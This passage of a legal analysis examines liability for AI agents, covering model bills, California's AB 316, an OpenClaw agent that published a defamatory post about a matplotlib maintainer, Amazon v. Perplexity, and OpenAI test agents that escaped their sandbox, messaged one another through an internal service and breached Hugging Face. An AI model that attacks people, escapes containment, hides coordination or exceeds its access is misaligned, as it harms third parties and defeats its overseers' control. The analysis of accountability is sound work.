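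In July 2026, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology published two model bills for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, goes further than the AI LEAD Act because the victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, a category that American courts already apply to activities such as blasting. However, it covers only catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

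- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

One heart attack is far below the threshold. But deaths from all of one developer's models count together over twelve months, so a fault that killed 100 patients at different clinics in a year could qualify. The developer must also have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, so the clinic's developer, which used 10²⁵ in the earlier calculation, would be exempt even if 100 patients died.

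The ARCH Act would make all frontier developers that contributed to the model jointly and severally liable. Deployers, hosting companies and firms that build products on the model would not be liable under the Act, though other laws would still apply to them. A developer that releases open weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, including those involving altered versions of its model. Foreseeability is a form of constructive knowledge, so the Act brings back part of the knowledge test for open-weight releases, which the developer can no longer control.

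The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the reasons. Victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the model. Desai's *‘Strict liability’* argues more generally that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

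Strict liability would also reduce a problem that arose in *Garcia*, where Google's own safety research became evidence against it. A developer that must pay regardless of what it knew gains nothing in court by avoiding such research. But strict liability for altered open weights makes developers liable for misuse that they may have no practical way to prevent. Some would make their models safer, and others would stop publishing them. Whether it is better to withhold a model depends on how dangerous it is, which is perhaps why the institute limited the rule to catastrophes.

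The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), deals with ordinary injuries. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless the developer proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, releasing the model would enable. Developers of open weights would therefore find it very hard to pass responsibility to a fine-tuner. The AI LEAD Act reaches a similar result less directly, through the words "authorized or reasonably anticipated".

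This bill could reach the clinic's developer despite its smaller training run. A company qualifies either by using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or by developing a general model that could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. The patient would still need to prove a defect, but the bill lists evidence that a court should consider, including whether the developer tested the model in high-risk fields where people would foreseeably use it and whether a person could realistically have overruled the model in time.

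Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct caused the harm would be jointly and severally liable. In dividing the loss among them, a court would consider how much information each had about the model's risks. Knowledge would therefore affect a company's share of the loss rather than whether it is liable, which suits a supply chain in which each company has only part of the information.

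### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some civil lawsuits when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their models at work. *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability In Certain Uses* (PYMNTS, 2025) explains that a developer would qualify only if it published its main design specifications and a model card, a document that describes what a model can and cannot do. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output.

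Lummis argues that current law discourages innovation by exposing developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She also wants one federal standard instead of different rules in each state. The bill applies the knowledge and control tests coherently, since the developer passes on its knowledge and the professional then has both that knowledge and the final decision.

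Like the new EU rule on sharing "known limitations", this works only if the developer has tested its model enough to have useful information to share. A doctor with two minutes per patient may also be unable to check an answer properly, and that lack of time is often why she wanted the tool.

The booking agent would probably fall outside the RISE Act because it answered the patient without a professional involved. If it had drafted a reply for a nurse to approve, the developer might have been immune. Even then, the developer's model card would have described the base model rather than the version the software firm had altered.

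| | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | Developers, through design and warnings. Deployers, by not modifying or misusing the system. | Frontier developers, through training and release decisions. | The professional, by checking the output. |
| Who knew, or should have known? | This matters for carelessness and warnings, but not for strict liability. | This does not matter, except that harm from open weights must be foreseeable. | The professional, once the developer has published its documents. |
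| At what moment? | For warnings, when the product leaves the developer's control. | For open weights, within five years of release. | When the professional relies on the output. |
| What turns on the answer? | Who pays damages, unless the developer cannot pay. | Who pays for a catastrophe. | Whether the developer is immune. |

### California's rule on autonomy

California has already enacted a more modest law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety co-sponsored the bill, according to an Assembly committee analysis. Supporters argued that companies should not escape liability by blaming the AI. Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and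 TechNet, called the bill premature and said it would stifle innovation and increase liability. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had passed it 12 to 0.

The law does not create a new claim, so the opponents' fear of greater liability seems exaggerated. The patient must still prove that somebody was careless or sold a defective product. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another company was at fault. The clinic, for example, could argue that the developer had supplied a faulty model, but not that the agent chose the appointment by itself.

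The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. Defendants in California can no longer escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they may still succeed by arguing that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Both arguments can describe the same event, so if courts accept the second too readily, the law will have changed little except the wording of the defence. A court could avoid this by requiring only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, such as a booking agent mishandling an urgent message, rather than the exact steps the agent took.

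### Support and prospects

Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. "Why should AI be treated any differently?" he said when he and Durbin introduced their bill (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and several groups concerned with children's safety online, according to a fact sheet from the Senate Judiciary Committee. One AI company, Bria AI, also endorsed it. The sponsors emphasise that the bill leaves companies to choose their own safety measures.

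The Drug and Device Law Blog objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots as the cause of teenagers' deaths, although no court had found a company liable for such a death when the blog discussed the bill in December 2025. This is a fair criticism of the findings, but it is weaker as a criticism of the bill itself, because each claimant would still have to prove causation.

The Trump administration supports liability in principle but prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Legal experts doubt that current law achieves this. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by an agent or how careful its developer must be. Bessent's principle also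 leaves open who counts as the creator when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it.

Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His and Lummis's bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, deals with sexual images published without consent. Trahan's proposal is still a discussion draft, and the Future of Life Institute's model bills have no force unless a state adopts them.

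Another draft bill, which Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released in March 2026, would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, but it would also override state AI regulation (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The AI LEAD Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed. This difference could matter as much to injured people as the definition of a developer, because for now they have to rely mostly on existing law (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026), which for the clinic's patient means state law.

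## Agents built on another company's model: the OpenClaw incident and Amazon v. Perplexity

California's law stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but courts must still decide which defendant is responsible. That is difficult when an agent's model, scaffold and deployment come from parties who have never dealt with one another. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free open-source scaffold, published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer. Six months later, an American appeals court considered whether the AI company Perplexity enters Amazon's computers when its assistant shops in a customer's account.

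### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a user named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The change responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison's (2026) blog note *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh closed the proposal. In his own account, whose title Willison borrowed, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and that he had prepared this task for beginners. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

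The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, dated 11 February. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. It later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where commenters had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then withdrew an article about the affair because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

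GitHub's records show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that nobody was directing it at the time.

### What the deployer disclosed

The deployer came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, gave the agent its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did.

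The deployer had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent told them about the negative reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

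They also shared the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-text file that OpenClaw uses to set an agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also told the agent not to be offensive or leak private information, and added, "Everything else is fair game". Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

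An OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself, and the deployer did not know when those two instructions were added or changed. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session.

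These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. They rest partly on the deployer's statement, which nobody can verify, and there are no activity logs beyond GitHub. Other evidence doesn't depend on that statement. The agent produced its long, researched posts faster than a person could have. The posts also have plain apostrophes, while the deployer's statement has the curly ones that a word processor inserts.

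### What each party could see and stop

The model developers saw at most fragments of the project. A developer that ran its model on its own servers could have refused to generate the post or closed the deployer's account. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. That comparison may not hold, because the scaffold might have prompted the model only to respond to a rejected proposal in keeping with the SOUL.md file, without requesting an attack. Once the story spread, a developer that kept logs could have searched them for the text of the post and found the account behind it. If the model ran on the deployer's own machine, its developer could have done none of this.

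OpenClaw's creators wrote the default SOUL.md, which encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and which included the line "This file is yours to evolve". They could have required human approval by default before an agent published anything, but they could not see or stop a copy running on someone else's virtual machine. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw had come out only about two weeks earlier, so its creators had little experience to learn from. Still, a careful programmer could have predicted that an agent allowed to rewrite its own instructions might drift away from them. After the incident, the creators could publish a warning and a safer default, but the new default would help only people who installed it.

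The scaffold authors' legal position depends heavily on which law applies. The AI LEAD Act could make them strictly liable as developers if the scaffold was defective. The EU's Product Liability Directive would exclude them if they supplied the software outside a commercial activity. Under the component theory in *Garcia*, a claimant might argue that the default file was a defective part. The authors would answer that the deployer's version differed substantially from the default, although OpenClaw invites such changes.

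The deployer had the most control at every stage. They could have read each post before it went out, denied the agent access to the blog or switched it off. Before publication they had no actual knowledge of the attack, partly because they had told the agent not to ask. Constructive knowledge is easier to establish. A careful person would have reread a file that the software could change, and would have foreseen that an unsupervised agent told not to stand down might eventually insult somebody in a blog post. Once the agent reported the angry reaction, the deployer knew there was a problem and could have removed the post within minutes. The six days that followed are the strongest evidence against them, because they had both knowledge and control throughout.

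Even in a California court, the deployer could dispute whether the attack was foreseeable or whether the post was defamatory. Shambaugh calls it defamatory, but a judge would have to separate false statements of fact from insults and opinions, which generally cannot support a claim.

### Tracing an unknown deployer

None of this helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could prove control of the agent without revealing their identity by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He later found clues to the deployer's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

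A victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub or a model provider to hand over account records. Courts often require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The order helps only if the records identify a real person. A company that hosts a model usually has its customers' payment details, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of someone who runs it on a home computer. If the deployer switches between providers, the victim must also find out which provider's model wrote the offending text.

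Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, make them traceable to their owners and hold those owners liable, and he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. Platforms would first have to work out which accounts are agents. He mentions an early Tsinghua University study that estimated humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The rules would also reduce the privacy of honest contributors, many of whom use pseudonyms. A reasonable compromise would be for platforms to verify a contact for each declared agent and release the name only under a court order. Someone planning harassment would not declare the agent, but careless hobbyists like Rathbun's deployer probably would.

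### Amazon's claims against Perplexity

Perplexity's shopping agent raised a similar problem because Amazon could not tell it apart from an ordinary customer, although Perplexity's identity was never in doubt. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, text that a browser sends to identify itself, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter.

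In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a website may revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. Under that ruling, the company breaks the law if it keeps accessing the site after a cease-and-desist letter.

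Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). At this stage, the site owner's refusal outweighed the user's permission. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold while Perplexity appealed (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

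### Whose access it was

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It held that Amazon would probably lose because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court did not decide whether permission or refusal should prevail.

The judges relied on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. When the customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. The judges concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They also concluded that the assistant could not be the party accessing Amazon, because it was "a tool, not a person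 for statutory purposes".

EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, considers this legally and technically correct. It seems accurate as a description of network traffic. But calling the assistant a tool does not establish who was using it. The customer chose the task and Perplexity's servers helped determine the steps, so they could both have been using it.

This matters more under the California statute, which also covers a person who causes someone else's unauthorised access. Instructions from Perplexity's servers arguably cause the clicks that follow. The court still rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one, and this is the least convincing part of the ruling.

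The judges also feared that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, and courts must read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Yet treating the customer as the person who accesses the site could expose the customer to Amazon's claims, a problem that law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court noted only that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

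The ruling is narrow in other ways. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. The reasoning also depends on Comet running on the customer's computer. If an agent ran in its maker's data centre and contacted Amazon from there, the maker would look much more like the company in *Power Ventures*.

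Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for AI agents entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not enter Amazon's systems. If Amazon proves that they did, the ruling loses its main factual basis.

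Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before it filed that complaint, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon's store from the agent. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon has therefore turned to contract law, where its refusal to authorise an agent clearly has legal effect, at least against people who accepted its terms. But a retailer has little to gain from suing its own customers, so for now Amazon's practical remedy is to block agents, which it can do only if it can recognise them.

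### The scaffold company and its model supplier

Perplexity knew about Amazon's refusal before it released Comet, and it could have identified the assistant or programmed it to avoid Amazon. These two facts would easily satisfy the knowledge and control tests, but neither affected how the Ninth Circuit defined access. Both could matter in the tort claims the court left open.

Suppose another company supplies the model behind such an assistant and runs it on its own servers. The supplier receives the screenshots from the scaffold company and sends back the next step. If returning instructions is not access for the scaffold company, it can hardly be access for the supplier. A later court might decide that steering a browser does cause access, and the supplier would then be technically involved in the same way as its customer. They would still differ in knowledge, because the retailer sent its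 refusal to the scaffold company and the supplier may never have seen it. Even if the retailer wrote to the supplier as well, the supplier could only tell its customer to stop or withdraw the model from it, whereas the scaffold company could exclude one website.

OpenClaw's developers are further removed from an agent's actions than Perplexity is, because their servers play no part in its tasks. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers of agent software do for their users, and to treat a provider as the responsible actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He warns that this would produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. It could also give providers a reason to leave agents unsupervised, because monitoring an agent's actions would make them more likely to be held responsible.

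| | OpenClaw incident | *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | The deployer, by reviewing posts or switching the agent off. The scaffold's authors, through safer defaults. | Perplexity, by identifying the assistant or excluding Amazon. The customer, by not using it there. |
| Who knew, or should have known? | The deployer should have foreseen trouble, and knew of it once the agent reported the reaction. | Perplexity knew of Amazon's refusal before release. |
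| At what moment? | Before publication for carelessness, and during the next six days for failing to act. | When the assistant used the store, though knowledge did not decide the appeal. |
| What turned on the answer? | Possible liability for defamation or negligence, which no court has decided. | Whether the injunction stood. It fell because the customer was the one accessing the site. |

### Whether an agent should bind its deployer like an employee

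The Ninth Circuit's approach works best when a person gives an agent a specific errand. A customer who asks for batteries from Amazon has chosen the website and the purpose. Rathbun's deployer chose neither Shambaugh nor the attack, so calling the agent their tool doesn't settle whether they are responsible for how it pursued its general task.

Bruce Schneier, who agreed with the Munich ruling on AI Overviews, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent should bind its deployer as an employee would bind an employer. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had told them not to. An employee with authority to buy can also commit the employer to a contract. Under this rule, Shambaugh would not have to prove what the deployer knew. Blogging about its work was part of the agent's job, and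 the attack was a bad way of doing that job. The clinic would likewise be responsible for its booking agent's reply to the patient, even if no one there had been careless.

The rule would remove the advantage of avoiding knowledge of what an agent does. Under any test based on actual knowledge, someone who tells an agent to stop asking questions benefits from learning less about its actions. An employer gains nothing by knowing less, because its liability for what employees do in their jobs generally doesn't depend on what it knew.

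Courts would have to adjust the rule to apply it to software, however. American agency law recognises only persons as agents and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer's liability also depends on the employee having done something wrong, which often means acting carelessly or with a particular intention, and a program has no state of mind that the law recognises. A court could instead ask whether a human employee who published the same post would have been at fault. Ramakrishnan proposes much the same test for AI conduct that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. Courts would also have to limit the excuse that an employee was pursuing a personal venture, or deployers would use it to revive the autonomy defence that California has abolished.

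The legal scholar Noam Kolt and others object that a deployer cannot inspect or correct a model the way an employer can with an employee. A manager can ask employees for their reasons, retrain them and dismiss them. Most deployers cannot see why a model produced an answer, and they cannot change its weights if another company hosts it. A comment posted from Rathbun's own account similarly argued that a deployer can do little beyond adding a note to the system prompt. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused but said it explained the basic problem well.

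The objection is right about the model, but the deployer has more control than it suggests. Rathbun's deployer could edit the SOUL.md file, choose another model, require approval for each post or shut everything down. Employers can't read their employees' minds either, and the law holds them liable mainly because they assign the work and benefit from it. Kolt's point is a stronger argument against leaving the whole loss with the deployer. If the clinic compensates the patient and then shows that the base model was faulty, it should be able to recover from the developer. Kolt's point also supports treating consumers more leniently, because a business can insure against its agent's mistakes and raise its prices, but a shopper whose assistant orders too much usually cannot.

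In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court applied agency law to the software vendor, which is a legal person, so the legal status of the software itself did not matter. Derek Mobley alleged that employers using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue claims against Workday as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. Mobley could sue Workday directly because anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents. The judge did not decide whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

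This reasoning fits companies that run a decision-making service for a customer better than those that publish a scaffold and never hear from its users. The software firm in the clinic example falls between the two. If it maintained the booking agent and the clinic had handed over the task of deciding who gets which appointment, the firm would resemble Workday. But Mobley's claim relied on statutes that make agents liable for discrimination, and the patient would need a comparable basis in negligence law.

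## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the AI Agent Accountability Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models and ran them as agents on its own systems, so it was both the model developer and the agent deployer. OpenAI was also easy to identify, unlike the person behind the OpenClaw agent. But the main American hacking law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone.

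### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it was testing how well its models could hack. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

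The trouble had started two months earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the early dates below from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The later dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*.

- 8 May: An agent with an impossible task tried to attack an internal software service. Other agents soon began using the service to leave one another messages.
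- 26 May: Agents gained indirect access to the internet for the first time.
- 26 June: Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the same service.
- 4 July: Their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week by an autonomous AI agent system.
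- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had been involved.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. Five of the datasets belonged to customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The number of agents is less certain. California's attorney general counts about 700 over roughly two and a half days, while *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a later Senate hearing, gives about 1,200.

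Three parties could have prevented the harm in the example of the clinic's booking agent, but here OpenAI held nearly all the relevant powers. It chose the training, built the sandbox, decided which safeguards to disable and could have stopped the test at any time. Other organisations contributed a little, because the agents used credentials that those organisations had left exposed. But OpenAI concluded in its own report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. A test of hacking ability requires a model that doesn't refuse to hack, but it is much less obvious that the test requires leaving out those guardrails.

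### What the hacking statute requires a defendant to know

To bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor would first have to show whose access it was. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the access was the customer's, but OpenAI's agents had no customer and ran on the company's own systems, so OpenAI is the only plausible candidate. Proving OpenAI's state of mind would be much harder.

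Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A person who opens a stranger's account believing it is his own has not committed the crime. A company generally acts and knows things through its employees. None of OpenAI's employees directed the attack, and according to the company, none knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face had already responded.

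In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose program had spread out of his control and clogged thousands of computers across the early internet. Morris had not intended the damage, but he could be convicted because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff intended neither the entry nor the damage. The current statute covers some reckless damage, but only by somebody who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

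Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under the present statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the same gap to the Senate. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make the report read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession.

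Ohm's substitution conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the intent that prosecutors lack. When an employee breaks into a computer, a court can often attribute the employee's intentions to the employer, but a program has no intentions in law. Schneier and Sanders' proposal to treat agents like employees would fill this gap for compensation claims. Convicting a company of a crime based on intentions that a court had imagined for its software would be a much bigger step.

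### Whether earlier incidents amount to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI governance, thinks AI companies can no longer claim they didn't know their agents could hack somebody. He argues that only the first company whose agents did so could claim that. After a second, third or fourth incident, he told Johnson, a further one is at the very least "knowing".

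This argument is stronger for some facts than for others. OpenAI knew that its models might be able to hack, because it was testing for that. By 4 July it also knew that agents had compromised one of its internal services. But it could have known both of these things without knowing that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, which is what made the access unauthorised.

A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI did not need to know the victim's name, since Morris did not know which computers his program would enter. If OpenAI's staff knew that agents were loose on the internet and breaking into whatever they found, and let them continue, a court might well accept that as knowledge. The case would then depend on what the staff understood in May and June. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its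 models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Those signs are evidence of carelessness if nobody noticed them, but could be evidence of knowledge if staff read them and set them aside.

American courts also treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, which is called wilful blindness. Disabling safeguards may have kept OpenAI from seeing what its agents were doing. But the company had another reason for disabling them, so it would be difficult to prove that it did so to avoid finding out.

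General awareness of a risk was not enough to make the platforms liable in *YouTube and Cyando* or *Taamneh*, but those platforms were dealing with strangers' conduct. OpenAI could have stopped its whole test without knowing which website the agents would attack next. It makes sense to expect more from a company that is generally aware of a danger when it can also act on it.

In law, however, this kind of fault is usually recklessness or negligence, not knowledge. A person is reckless if they consciously take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Repeated incidents are strong evidence of both, but they do not show that anyone knew of the next intrusion while it was happening. Kajunju's argument is therefore a better reason to change the CFAA than to bring charges under it. He accepts that applying the statute to agents could be complicated.

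Negligence law already offers a strong argument that deployers should foresee such harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents place harm of this kind within what a deployer knows or ought to know. Citing cases from several common-law countries, it ties foreseeability to the general kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and not an excuse. On this view, the reports on Hugging Face put every company that runs capable agents on notice, not only OpenAI. That notice covers only similar harm. A clinic that read about the breach would have reason to restrict its booking agent's access to other computers, but would not have learned how the agent might handle a patient with chest pain.

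OpenAI has since disclosed further incidents, some involving government websites. 葉 reports that Senator Josh Hawley listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. An incident counts as notice only if the company learned of it before the harm in question. If agents had entered a government site in June but OpenAI found out in September, the intrusion would not add to what the company knew in July, though it would count against the company in any case over later harm.

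The same rule makes it hard to say which incident was the first. Under Kajunju's argument, OpenAI seems to have an excuse for the Hugging Face attack if its agents had never hacked an outside organisation before. But if attacks on OpenAI's own systems count, the company had a warning before mid-July.

### Separate standards for operators and developers

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the CFAA so that an agent's operator (its deployer) and its developer could both face criminal and civil liability for hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against them. 葉 describes different standards for operators and developers.

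**An operator** would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The wording is awkward because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind. When Hawley announced his plans, Roll Call reported a simpler version in which users would be liable for reckless deployment.

The difference between recklessness and knowledge could decide cases. Suppose a company sees its agent break into a supplier's database, tells it not to do that again and restarts it without further precautions. A week later, the agent breaks into another supplier's database. The company probably acted recklessly, since it knew of a serious risk and took it. But if the law required the company to know that the agent would hack again, it could answer that it had believed its instruction would work.

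A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against that. Because "should have known" covers constructive knowledge, a developer could not protect itself by never testing the agent for this ability. More importantly, the standard requires only awareness of what the agent can do, whereas the present CFAA requires awareness of facts about a particular intrusion.

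Developers of the most capable models test them for hacking, so they could rarely deny knowing about the risk. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In a case like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could argue that the agents had exploited a flaw nobody knew about, and that leaving every safeguard on would have made the test misleading. A claimant would answer that the developer's production guardrails would have caught the attack. The claimant seems to have the better argument, at least if the guardrails could have monitored the agents without changing their behaviour.

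OpenAI would fall under both standards because it was both developer and deployer. The standards would matter more when those are different companies. If the clinic's booking agent hacked a hospital's calendar to find free appointments, the clinic would be liable only if it had consciously run that risk, while the developer could be liable for a danger it had merely overlooked. Dividing liability by control in this way is quite sensible, since the clinic cannot test a model for hacking as well as its developer can. Much would depend on whether the "developer" is the company that trained the base model or the software firm that built the product.

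Reasonable safeguards are also harder to define for open-weight models. The senators heard that users can remove such models' safety limits, and the British security company Mindgard got dangerous answers from one of them, Kimi K3. A court could judge the safeguards as they stood at release, which would favour any developer whose model refused to hack then. Or it could ask whether the safeguards were likely to survive ordinary fine-tuning, a question that also arises in product liability law.

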